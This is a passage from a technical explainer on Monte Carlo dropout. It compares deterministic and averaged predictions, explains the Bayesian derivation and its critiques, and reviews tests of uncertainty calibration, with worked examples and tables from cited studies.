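where α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Dividing each *M*ₖ by their sum *Z* makes the results add up to 1. The log loss of this predictor is never higher than the average log loss of single passes, for two reasons:

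1. By Jensen's inequality, ln E[*q*ₖ^α] ≥ α E[ln *q*ₖ]. Dividing by α gives ln *M*ₖ ≥ E[ln *q*ₖ].
2. Like the geometric mean, a power mean with α of at most 1 is never larger than the arithmetic mean. *Z* is therefore at most 1, and dividing by it can only raise the probability of the true class.

Lowering the training loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of every predictor in the family. Melis and colleagues state the same result for log-probabilities, where the objective is a lower bound.

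The earlier cat-or-dog classifier shows how the predictors differ. Its four masks give "cat" probabilities of 0.88, 0.98, 0.12 and 0.50.

| | Probability of "cat" | Log loss if it is a cat | Log loss if it is a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single passes, on average | | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Power mean, α = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 1.09 |
| Geometric mean, same as the deterministic pass | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |

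All three means beat the average single pass, whether the picture shows a cat or a dog. But the deterministic pass is the best of the three if the picture shows a cat and the worst if it shows a dog. Over many such pictures, the deterministic pass has a lower log loss than the arithmetic mean only if more than about 68% of them show cats.

Melis and colleagues then extend the family by lowering the dropout rate at evaluation. With dropout off, the passes don't vary, so the bound equals the loss. If lowering the rate leaves the average prediction unchanged, the bound also tends to improve as the passes vary less, and it is best with dropout off.

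Lowering the dropout rate at evaluation can shift the average prediction, though, and Melis and colleagues have no theoretical answer to this. They rely on experiments, such as the one described earlier, in which a language model's training loss rose steadily with that rate. They trained that model on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, and report very similar results on other datasets.

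### Which predictor did better on new data?

The order changed on data that the networks had not trained on. These are log losses on validation data, with the arithmetic mean for the averaged predictions:

| | Dropout off | Mean prediction at the training rate | Mean prediction at 0.8 of the training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.070 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Enwik8 (Wikipedia, by character) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
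| Penn Treebank (by word) | 4.110 | 4.080 | 4.061 |
| Wikitext-2 (Wikipedia, by word) | 4.236 | 4.228 | 4.203 |

Switching dropout off was clearly better on MNIST, while averaging was better on all three language tasks. Melis and colleagues suspected that averaging helped there by smoothing the predictions, moving probability from the most likely words to less likely ones.

In the cat example, averaging lowers the top probability from 0.73 to 0.62. Raising the softmax temperature of the deterministic pass to about 2 has the same effect. Melis and colleagues tested whether smoothing explained the gain by choosing the best temperature for each predictor on the validation data and applying it to the test data. The table gives the results as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the log loss. A perplexity of 58.6 corresponds to guessing among 58.6 equally likely words.

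| | Penn Treebank | Penn Treebank, best temperature | Wikitext-2 | Wikitext-2, best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout off | 58.6 | 56.0 | 65.9 | 64.5 |
| Mean prediction at the training rate | 56.5 | 56.3 | 65.5 | 64.9 |
| Mean prediction at 0.8 of the training rate | 55.3 | 55.3 | 63.7 | 63.7 |

On Penn Treebank, the best averaging method in the table improved perplexity by 3.3 points, and tuning the temperature alone improved it by 2.6. On Wikitext-2, the figures are 2.2 and 1.4. So most of the gain came from smoothing, which needs only one pass. With its temperature tuned, the deterministic pass beat averaging at the full training dropout rate on both datasets.

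Averaging at 0.8 of the dropout rate kept a small lead, possibly because a temperature adjusts every prediction in the same way, whereas averaging smooths more where the dropout masks disagree. But the lead on Penn Treebank is also uncertain. On the validation data, averaging at this rate tied with a power mean that scored 55.7 on the test data, only 0.3 points better than the deterministic pass.

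Melis and colleagues estimate that searching for a good temperature on part of the validation data takes orders of magnitude less time than Monte Carlo dropout. They also suggest using the deterministic pass with a tuned temperature to compare training settings, which improved their results by about half a perplexity point.

### Why rare words matter

Log loss heavily penalises probabilities that are too low, and a language model has thousands of words to which it gives very little probability. Melis and colleagues grouped the words in Penn Treebank by frequency and compared the log losses:

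| Frequency of the word | Training, dropout off | Training, mean prediction | Validation, dropout off | Validation, mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25,000 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Under 500 | 4.07 | 4.29 | 6.49 | 6.39 |
| Under 20 | 4.00 | 4.33 | 9.20 | 8.97 |

Switching dropout off beat averaging for every group of words on the training data. On new text, it was still better for common words, but averaging was better for rare ones. Loss on the rarest words more than doubled from training to validation, so the network had learned where they occurred in the training text and gave them far too little probability elsewhere. Averaging corrected some of this by raising their typical probability on new text from about 0.00010 to 0.00013, which lowered their loss by 0.23.

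The sizes in this table may not be exact. Weighted by the number of words in each group, its validation losses average 4.12 with dropout off and 4.13 for the mean prediction, but the main results are 4.110 and 4.080. The temperature experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the smoothing explanation than this table is.

MNIST has no rare classes. Melis and colleagues note that its ten digits are equally distributed in the training and test data, and suggest that the network therefore needs no further smoothing.

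Smoothing can also do harm if a network is already underconfident. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, trained two kinds of network to identify brain tumours in scans, five times each. Their accuracy was higher than their confidence, probably in part because Sharma used label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain. These are the expected calibration errors:

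| | Dropout off | Mean of 20 passes | Dropout off, tuned temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.072 | 0.074 | 0.016 |

The best temperature averaged 0.62, which raises confidence. Averaging passes usually lowers confidence, so it could not correct the model's underconfidence. Sharma concludes that either averaging or temperature scaling restores calibration, but in these results only temperature scaling does.

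### Is the deterministic network the one that dropout trains?

Melis and colleagues conclude that dropout "trains a deterministic model first and foremost". There is a good argument for this when dropout comes only before the last layer, because the average single-pass loss then splits exactly into the deterministic pass's loss and a penalty for disagreement between masks. In the cat example, the loss is 0.74 = 0.31 + 0.43 for a cat and 1.74 = 1.31 + 0.43 for a dog. The penalty, −ln *Z* for the geometric mean, is the same whichever answer is right. Training therefore fits the deterministic network to the labels while pushing the subnetworks to agree.

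But one can also split the same loss around the mean prediction, which gives 0.74 = 0.48 + 0.26 for a cat and 1.74 = 0.97 + 0.77 for a dog. This split is equally valid, though less tidy because its second term depends on the right answer.

The Bayesian view, by contrast, treats the random masks as samples from a distribution over plausible weights, so the correct prediction is the average of the predictions over that distribution. Burt, Ísaksson and colleagues illustrate this in an undated student poster, *Dropout as A Variational Approximation to Bayesian Neural Networks*. At a dropout rate of 0.5, each mask corresponds to one corner of a box in weight space, and the deterministic network is at the centre. Training evaluates the network only at the corners. On this view, the deterministic pass is a biased approximation because it averages the weights instead of the predictions.

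Melis and colleagues reasonably object that a Bayesian distribution over weights should narrow as data accumulate, but with a fixed dropout rate it doesn't, a point they credit to Osband. Averaging over too wide a distribution doesn't necessarily give the best prediction.

The bound can't establish whether averaging beats switching dropout off, because many models share it. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* shows that dropout's objective is also a lower bound for a model in which the noise is part of the prior (the assumptions about the weights before seeing any data). A tighter bound also concerns only how well a model fits the training data, which doesn't guarantee better predictions on new data. For the rarest words in Penn Treebank, the deterministic pass gave a better fit in training but worse predictions in validation.

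The claim therefore reasonably describes what training optimises, but it doesn't justify switching dropout off. Melis and colleagues themselves recommend training once and choosing the predictor on validation data.

### Choosing the evaluation rate

The dropout rate at evaluation can be anywhere between 0 and the training rate. Burt and colleagues describe adjusting it as a way to trade bias against variance. A rate of 0 removes the sampling noise but can shift the prediction away from the average over the training masks. Using the training rate removes this bias but adds the most noise.

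The earlier ReLU with contributions of 2 and −1 makes the trade-off concrete. Its mean output at an evaluation rate of *p* is 1 + *p*, so the target at a training rate of 0.5 is 1.5. The variance of a single pass is 1 + 4*p*/(1 − *p*) − (1 + *p*)². The table gives the expected squared distance from 1.5, which is (0.5 − *p*)² plus the variance divided by *T*:

| Evaluation rate | 1 pass | 10 passes | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
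|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| 0.4 | 1.72 | 0.18 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.28 | 0.028 | 0.003 |

Switching dropout off is best with one pass, and a rate of 0.25 is the best of the four with ten passes. The full training rate is clearly best only with very many passes. Engineers should therefore choose the rate based on how many passes the finished system will run.

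This example takes the exact average at the training rate as the target, but another rate may predict new data better. For Penn Treebank words with a frequency under 500, lowering the rate to 0.8 times its training value kept the whole benefit of averaging, with a validation loss of 6.39 at both rates. For the most common words, it reduced the harm from averaging, and the loss fell from 1.68 to 1.64. This may explain why 0.8 did best overall.

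Other studies show how much the best rate depends on the task and the goal:

- *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) found the highest accuracy at rates between 0.08 and 0.18. Its networks trained with dropout at the rate under test, so the result doesn't isolate the evaluation rate.
- *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tried rates of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 on 100 examples for each language model and set of mathematics problems. The aim was better confidence estimates, not accuracy. Four of the five models needed a higher rate on the hardest problems than on the other two sets.
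- *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) tuned the rate for models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. The best rate for calibration was above 0.5 on most datasets, but the validation results had no clear optimum. On one set of product records, Monte Carlo dropout significantly lowered F1, a score that counts both missed matches and false ones.

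A search over rates should include 0, with a tuned temperature. Otherwise it can't show whether averaging is worth its cost.

### Recent comparisons on the same network

Few recent studies report the accuracy of both methods for the same network. Gardoș does so for the two deepfake detectors, and neither method is clearly more accurate. With the larger network, the mean of 20 passes classified three fewer images correctly than the deterministic pass in the main results and five more in the repeat. With the smaller network, it classified two fewer correctly. Averaging worsened log loss, which rose from 0.075 to 0.082 in the larger network and from 0.181 to 0.185 in the smaller one.

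Maganti's retina study reports much larger gains with averaging, but they are hard to explain by averaging alone. The Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true vessels, was 0.736 with dropout off and 0.763 for the mean of 30 passes. The calibration error fell from 0.245 to 0.035. The network has dropout only before its last layer and sorts each pixel into one of two classes. With this design, averaging can change a pixel's label only if its scores are spread unevenly around their mean, and usually only if the pixel was already close to the threshold. The two sets of results may therefore come from different networks or different processing.

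Burt and colleagues also found a larger gain than Srivastava and colleagues did on MNIST. They then replaced a growing share of each image's pixels with noise:

| Corrupted pixels | Accuracy, dropout off | Accuracy, mean prediction | Confidence, dropout off | Confidence, mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.3% | 97.6% | 96.6% | 95.9% |
| 20% | 93.2% | 94.1% | 91.1% | 88.8% |
| 40% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 77.9% | 73.0% |
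| 60% | 41.0% | 44.0% | 67.4% | 59.1% |

Averaging lowered confidence at every noise level, as the smoothing explanation predicts. It also raised accuracy at three of the four levels, which applying a temperature to a deterministic pass cannot do. However, the network was fairly weak for MNIST, with 3.7% error on clean digits when dropout was off, so its deterministic pass may have had more room for improvement.

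Averaging can also improve accuracy when the deterministic pass has a systematic error, as in the antibody program with layer normalisation directly after dropout. But there, too, correcting the deterministic pass gave nearly the same benefit, so it is worth checking for such errors and tuning the temperature before running many passes.

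## What does the spread between random passes measure?

The spread measures how much a network's output changes when different random sets of its units are dropped. Under a Bayesian reading of dropout, it also estimates how much uncertainty about the weights remains after training. A derivation supports that reading, but it shows only that dropout training fits an approximation to the posterior distribution over the weights, and in several simple cases that approximation is poor.

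### Averaging over plausible weights

Ordinary training picks one set of weights. A Bayesian treatment instead gives every possible set of weights a probability. It starts with a prior, which holds the probabilities before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability that those weights give to the training data *D*, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. These new probabilities are the posterior. To predict the label *y* of an input *x*, one averages over the posterior:

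*P*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *P*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *P*(*w* | *D*) d*w*

Suppose only three sets of weights are possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their predicted probabilities that a picture shows a cat are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The Bayesian prediction is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.65. The disagreement among the three predictions reflects uncertainty about the weights. As data accumulate, the posterior normally concentrates on fewer sets of weights, and the disagreement shrinks.

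Real networks have too many weights for anyone to compute this integral. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a distribution *q* from a family that is easy to sample, and adjusts *q* to match the posterior as closely as the family allows. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani show that dropout training does this for one family.

### From dropout to an approximate posterior

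The derivation is simplest for a network that predicts a number and uses the older arrangement, with no division in training.

1. Define *q*. Let *M* be the trainable weights. A mask sets all the weights leaving a dropped unit to zero, so each mask turns *M* into a different set of masked weights. The distribution of these masked weights is *q*. With the dropout rate fixed, training can change *q* only by changing *M*.
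2. Measure how far *q* is from the posterior with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over *q* of ln *q*(*w*) − ln *P*(*w* | *D*). It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. By Bayes' rule it equals −E[ln *P*(*D* | *w*)] + KL(*q*, prior) + ln *P*(*D*). The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so training has to minimise only the first two.
3. Estimate the first term with one random mask per training example. If the labels contain Gaussian noise with variance 1/*τ*, example *n* adds *τ*/2 × (*yₙ* − *fₙ*)² plus a constant, where *fₙ* is the output of the random pass.
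4. Approximate the second term. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/*l*², the term is about (1 − *p*)*l*²/2 × ‖*M*‖² plus a constant, where ‖*M*‖² is the sum of the squared weights.
5. Divide everything by *τN*, where *N* is the number of training examples. The objective becomes

(1/*N*) Σₙ ½(*yₙ* − *fₙ*)² + (1 − *p*)*l*²/(2*τN*) × ‖*M*‖²

This is the usual dropout loss with weight decay, a penalty of *λ* times the sum of the squared weights. Training a network this way already fits *q*, and each random pass runs the network with weights drawn from *q*. Averaging the passes therefore estimates the integral, with *q* in place of the posterior.

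Gal and Ghahramani also describe dropout as equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to functions instead of weights. This equivalence concerns the training objective and doesn't guarantee that *q* ends up close to the posterior.

### The predictive mean and variance

The predictive mean is the mean prediction *f̄*. For *T* random passes with outputs *f*₁ to *f*ₜ, the predictive variance is

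1/*τ* + (1/*T*) Σ *fᵢ*² − *f̄*²

The first term is the noise in the labels, and the rest is the variance between passes. Matching *λ* to the penalty in step 5 gives the precision:

*τ* = (1 − *p*)*l*² / (2*Nλ*)

With a dropout rate of 0.5, *l* = 1, 1,000 examples and a weight decay of 0.0001, *τ* = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the noise variance is 1/*τ* = 0.4. If the passes on some input have a variance of 2, the predictive variance is 2 + 0.4 = 2.4.

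The formula is easy to misuse. With 10,000 examples and the same weight decay, it gives a noise variance of 4, although the labels are no noisier than before. To describe the same noise, the weight decay has to be inversely proportional to the number of examples. The formula also assumes the older arrangement. Current software stores weights that are 1 − *p* times as large, which changes the formula to *τ* = *l*²/(2(1 − *p*)*Nλ*). At a rate of 0.5, using the wrong version makes *τ* wrong by a factor of four.

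In their tests, Gal and Ghahramani searched for the *τ* that best predicted validation data, set *l* to 0.01 for most datasets, and used the formula to calculate the weight decay. Their noise estimate therefore did not come from an arbitrary weight decay.

### What the assumptions do

- Dropout before every weight layer makes all the weights random. If a layer has no dropout, *q* treats its weights as known exactly, and the spread leaves out any uncertainty about them. This applies to the many classifiers with dropout only before the last layer.
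- The Gaussian prior produces the weight decay. A smaller *l* expresses a belief that the function changes quickly, and it weakens the penalty. A network trained without weight decay doesn't fit the derivation, because *τ* would be infinite.
- The approximation in step 4 needs many units. It also needs *q* to let each weight vary very slightly around its kept or dropped value. If this variation is exactly zero, the KL divergence is infinite, so Gal and Ghahramani set it to about the smallest size that a computer can represent and treat the resulting term as a constant. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that the dropout objective is therefore not strictly a variational one.
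- Gaussian noise produces the squared error. As Seoh (2019) points out in *Qualitative Analysis of Monte Carlo Dropout*, the term 1/*τ* is the same for every input. If some labels are much noisier than others, it will be too large for some inputs and too small for others.

The most important assumption is the family of distributions used to approximate the posterior. Dropout masks drop units independently, with probabilities the engineer sets beforehand, and the real posterior may look nothing like this.

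### Splitting a classifier's uncertainty in two

A classifier needs no separate noise term, because its class probabilities already allow for noise. The usual measure of its uncertainty is entropy, −Σₖ *q*ₖ ln *q*ₖ, where *q*ₖ is the probability of class *k*. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With two classes, it peaks at ln 2 ≈ 0.693, when each has probability 0.5.

The entropy of the mean prediction splits exactly into two parts:

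entropy of the mean = average entropy of the passes + mutual information

The mutual information is how much, on average, knowing the mask would reduce the uncertainty about the label. It equals Σₖ *q*ₖ ln(*q*ₖ/*q̄*ₖ) averaged over the passes, where *q̄*ₖ is the mean probability of class *k*. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the passes give the same probabilities.

| Two passes | Entropy of the mean | Average entropy | Mutual information |
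|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same mean prediction, (0.5, 0.5), for different reasons. In the first row, each pass is fairly confident, but the passes favor different classes. In the second, every pass gives the two classes roughly equal probability.

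Many researchers relate these parts to two kinds of uncertainty. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) defines *aleatoric* uncertainty as noise that more data cannot remove, and *epistemic* uncertainty as ignorance about which model explains the data, which more data can reduce. The average entropy then represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty. A picture too blurred for anyone to tell a cat from a dog should have high average entropy, while a clear picture of an unfamiliar breed should have high mutual information. The distinction matters for choosing which examples to label next, since labelling blurred pictures teaches the network little. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) separates the two kinds in Bayesian neural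 networks to help choose such examples.

In an example that fits this reading, Gal and Ghahramani rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps and ran each of the 12 images 100 times through a network trained on MNIST. The network labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For images in the middle of the rotation, the probability of a class could range from nearly 0 to nearly 1, depending on the dropout mask.

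### How far does that reading hold?

The average entropy reflects only what the subnetworks have learned. Early in training, a network may give every class about the same probability under every mask. Its mutual information is then close to zero, and nearly all of its uncertainty counts as noise, although more training would remove most of it.

Both parts also depend on the dropout rate. Take the earlier cat-or-dog classifier, whose two hidden units contribute 2 and −1 to the score for "cat", and change only the rate at evaluation:

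| Evaluation rate | Entropy of the mean | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 0.540 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.664 | 0.378 | 0.285 |

At a dropout rate of 0.5, the mutual information is five times as large and the supposed noise in the data is lower, even though the picture, the weights and the training data are the same in both rows.

Training at a different rate can partly make up for this, because the weights adapt. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with tanh units at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The spread was smaller at 0.1 early in training but almost the same at both rates by the end. But when Seoh fitted a small network to 20 noisy points from the curve *y* = *x*³, the spread grew as the rate rose from 0.1 to 0.5. It shrank at 0.9, but the mean prediction at that rate was nearly a flat line. So training doesn't reliably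 cancel the effect of the rate.

### Does the spread shrink as data grow?

With a fixed dropout rate, the spread need not shrink as the amount of data grows. Melis and colleagues credit this objection to Osband. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) sets out the argument.

They show more generally that copying every training example any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The training loss is an average over examples, so copies don't affect it, and the dropout rate and weight decay stay fixed. The spread is therefore the same whether the training set contains each observation once or a thousand times.

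They also work out the case of a linear unit that estimates the average of some measurements. It adds up *d* equal weights, each subject to dropout, and has no other input. By the earlier formula for the variance of such a unit, the standard deviation between passes is

*μ* × √(*p* / (*d*(1 − *p*)))

where *μ* is the mean prediction. The number of observations doesn't appear. With 10 units, a dropout rate of 0.5 and a mean prediction of 5, the standard deviation is always 1.6. The table compares it with a Bayesian posterior for the average, assuming measurement noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a very weak prior:

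| Observations | Standard deviation of the posterior | Standard deviation between passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 1.6 |

Using 1,000 units instead of 10 would lower the dropout figure to 0.16, although adding units provides no new information about the measurements. If the model had a bias, a trainable constant that dropout doesn't affect, and weight decay didn't apply to it, the best solution would be to set the bias to the observed average and every weight to zero. The spread would then be zero even after a single observation.

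Foong and colleagues qualify the general result by noting that, with a fixed prior, the derivation requires weight decay to fall as data grow, so an engineer who holds it constant is no longer following the Bayesian derivation. But reducing weight decay doesn't solve the problem for the linear unit, because its ratio of spread to mean doesn't depend on weight decay. Osband and colleagues also trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units on growing amounts of data, and its spread didn't settle towards zero either.

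The main reply is to learn the dropout rate. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal and colleagues accept that a fixed rate is a flaw. With the rate fixed, they point out, a network can remove its epistemic uncertainty completely only by setting its weights to zero, and then it can't fit the data. They return to the variational objective and keep a term that doesn't matter when the rate is fixed. For a layer with *K* droppable units, the penalty per training example is

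(1/*N*) × [(1 − *p*)*l*²/2 × ‖*M*‖² − *K* × *H*(*p*)]

where *H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) is the entropy of one mask entry. This entropy is highest at a rate of 0.5, so the second part pushes the rate towards 0.5. Its strength depends on *K*/*N*. In a layer of 1,024 units, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 1,024 × (0.693 − 0.325)/*N* to the objective. That is 38 per example with 10 examples, but only 0.04 with 10,000. With more data, a smaller improvement in fit is enough to justify a lower rate.

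Ordinary gradient methods can't adjust *p* through a mask of zeros and ones. Gal and colleagues therefore replace the choice between dropping and keeping a unit with a number between 0 and 1:

*z* = sigmoid((1/*t*) × [ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*) + ln *u* − ln(1 − *u*)])

Here *u* is a random number between 0 and 1, and the sigmoid maps any value into that range. If *t* is small, *z* is usually close to 0 (keep the unit) or 1 (drop it), but *z* still changes smoothly with *p*.

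One test of the method used noisy points from a straight line and a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the data grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the spread between passes also fell. The network's estimate of the noise's standard deviation approached the true value of 1.

This answers the objection in principle, but dropout rates of 0.2 to 0.4 are still high for a straight line with 10,000 points. Osband and colleagues add that learning the rate improves the approximation in the long run, but there is no guarantee of how quickly. The rate must also be learned during training, so this doesn't help someone who switches dropout back on in a finished network with a fixed rate.

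### Does dropout change the Bayesian model?

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) tested MC dropout on a problem with a known exact posterior. The data were noisy points from a curve, which was the sum of ten fixed bumps, each multiplied by an unknown weight. The exact posterior for the ten weights is a single smooth peak. Dropout on the weights instead gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate points. Training determines one point, and setting some of its coordinates to zero produces all the others. None of the 1,024 matched the true weights, so dropout gave the true model a probability of zero.

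That result doesn't mean dropout predicts poorly. Any finite set of points would almost certainly miss the true weights, even a million samples from the exact posterior, which would predict almost perfectly. For the same reason, dropout's KL divergence from the exact posterior is infinite, as an ordinary ensemble's would be. As Foong and colleagues argue, nearly all tasks depend on the distribution of the predictions, not of the weights.

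Le Folgoc and colleagues also raise a point that is harder to answer. They suggest reading dropout as a different Bayesian model, in which every weight has an on-off switch and a mask is one setting of all the switches. In a full treatment of that model, the data would change the probability of each mask, so a mask that removes a bump clearly needed to fit the data would become very unlikely. In dropout, each mask keeps the probability it had before any data arrived. The spread between passes therefore includes disagreement from subnetworks that are very unlikely given the training data.

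A different prior isn't a flaw in itself. Gal's 2016 thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, had already linked dropout to a "spike and slab" prior, which gives each weight some chance of being exactly zero. Learning the dropout rate lets the data influence how often units are dropped, but all the units in a layer share one rate, and individual masks never become more or less probable according to how well they fit the data.

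### Gaps between clusters of data

Suppose a network has training data at two separate clusters of inputs and none in between. Its predictions should be less certain in the gap. Foong and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and dropout on those units only, can't express this. The proof is short:

1. Dropout doesn't affect the input, so the activation of hidden unit *i* depends only on *x*. It is max(0, *aᵢ*(*x*)), where *aᵢ* is a linear function.
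2. The output adds up these activations, multiplied by the output weights *wᵢ*. By the formula for a linear unit, its variance over masks is *p*/(1 − *p*) × Σᵢ *wᵢ*² max(0, *aᵢ*(*x*))².
3. Each squared term is flat at zero on one side and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions is convex too.

Between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. So if the spread is small at both clusters, it is small everywhere on the line between them. In a network with two hidden units, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), output weights of 1 and a dropout rate of 0.5, the variance is *x*². For clusters at −1 and 1, the variance is 1 at the data and 0 in the middle of the gap, although it should be larger in the gap.

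No choice of prior, weight decay or training method can fix this, since the proof covers every setting of the weights. But not all Bayesian networks have this problem. Foong and colleagues compared dropout with two much more accurate ways of computing the posterior for a network with 50 hidden units. Both gave clearly higher uncertainty in the gap, while dropout's uncertainty was as low there as at the data.

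The proof doesn't apply to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues show that dropout networks with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous variance as closely as one likes, at any dropout rate between 0 and 1. But in their tests, training didn't find the weights that do this. Between the clusters, the standard deviation was often about ten times too small, and adding layers didn't help. When they started from weights that already gave the right uncertainty in the gap, training removed it, so the objective itself seems to be part of the cause.

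Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) found the same pattern in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They fitted networks with two hidden layers of 32 units to 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle. The spread stayed roughly constant across the range, including beyond the ends of the data. It widened in the gap when they combined networks trained from different starting weights, which suggests that drawing more masks from one trained network doesn't supply the missing information.

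The spread can widen as inputs move away from the training data. In Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiment, it widened with ReLU units but stayed bounded with tanh units. This may be partly because ReLU activations can keep growing with distance from the data, so dropping one changes the output more, whereas tanh activations can't exceed 1.

These failures can make the spread a poor guide to which training examples to add. Foong and colleagues chose 50 examples from a dataset about ship engines, each time adding the one with the largest spread. With one hidden layer, the final error was 0.69, compared with 0.22 for examples picked at random. With three layers, choosing by spread was slightly better than random, at 0.38 against 0.43. With one hidden layer, they kept choosing examples from clusters they had already sampled heavily because the spread there didn't fall, which is the problem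 Osband and colleagues describe.

All of these tests involve regression with few inputs, where it is easy to see what lies between the data. The spread may still be useful for a large image classifier, but the tests show that the Bayesian derivation alone isn't enough reason to trust it.

### The spread as sensitivity to missing units

A more modest reading, which needs no posterior, is that the spread measures how strongly a prediction depends on having all the units present. Suppose two inputs both get a score of 4 from the last layer, the first from four units that contribute 1 each and the second from one unit that contributes 4. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the variances are 4 and 16. The second is larger because dropping that one unit removes the whole score.

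This sensitivity is plausibly related to mistakes. Training penalises disagreement between masks only on the training examples, so inputs that resemble those examples should produce similar answers under most masks, while unfamiliar inputs may produce different ones.

The link can fail in both directions. The single unit that contributes 4 might be an excellent detector of cats, so the answer could be right even though dropping that unit can change it. In another network, hundreds of units might respond to a collar because only dogs wore collars in the training pictures. Nearly every mask would then give "dog" for a cat with a collar, and the spread would be small although the answer is wrong.

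On this reading, the size of the spread has no absolute meaning. Gal and Ghahramani state that dropout uncertainty isn't calibrated, and suggest comparing each input with others run through the same network. A standard deviation of 5 indicates high uncertainty if most inputs have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but low uncertainty if most have standard deviations between 10 and 15. Experiments are needed to test whether the inputs with the largest spread are the ones a network gets wrong.

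## How reliable are these uncertainty estimates in tests?

Monte Carlo dropout usually makes an overconfident network better calibrated, but temperature scaling often improves calibration more and needs only a single pass. Ensembles of separately trained networks are also generally better calibrated than Monte Carlo dropout. Uncertainty from random passes tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, but so does uncertainty from a single deterministic pass, and few studies check whether the random passes add anything to it.

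### Three separate tests

An uncertainty estimate can pass one test and fail another.

*Calibration* concerns whether confidence matches accuracy. The measure here is the expected calibration error (ECE).

*Error ranking* concerns whether wrong answers get higher uncertainty than right ones. One measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Another, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), is the average error rate as the network answers more and more of the inputs, starting with those it is most certain about. A lower AURC is better.

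*Detecting unfamiliar inputs* means having higher uncertainty on inputs unlike anything in the training data. AUROC can measure this too, with unfamiliar inputs in place of wrong answers.

Suppose a network gives 80 right answers with 99% confidence and 20 wrong ones with 98% confidence. Every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1, but its average confidence is 98.8% and its accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is about 0.19. A network that gives every input the same confidence can have an ECE of zero but can't rank errors.

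### What should MC dropout be compared with?

The alternative that needs the least compute is the deterministic pass with a tuned softmax temperature. With two classes, changing the temperature never changes the order of inputs by confidence, so it can improve calibration but not the ranking of likely errors. With more classes, it can change the ranking slightly.

A *deep ensemble* trains the same network several times from different random starting weights and averages the predictions. Five networks need five times as much computation as one, both in training and at test time. But they can arrive at quite different solutions, whereas dropout masks only vary one set of weights.

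In the best-known early comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested these methods and others on data increasingly unlike the training data. Calibration worsened for every method. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test data but fell behind as the data changed, and deep ensembles performed best overall.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

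Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, followed the same protocol with a smaller set of methods. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, on heavily corrupted versions of them, and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. MC dropout used a rate of 0.1 and four passes, and the ensemble had four networks. These are averages over five seeds:

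| | Single network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
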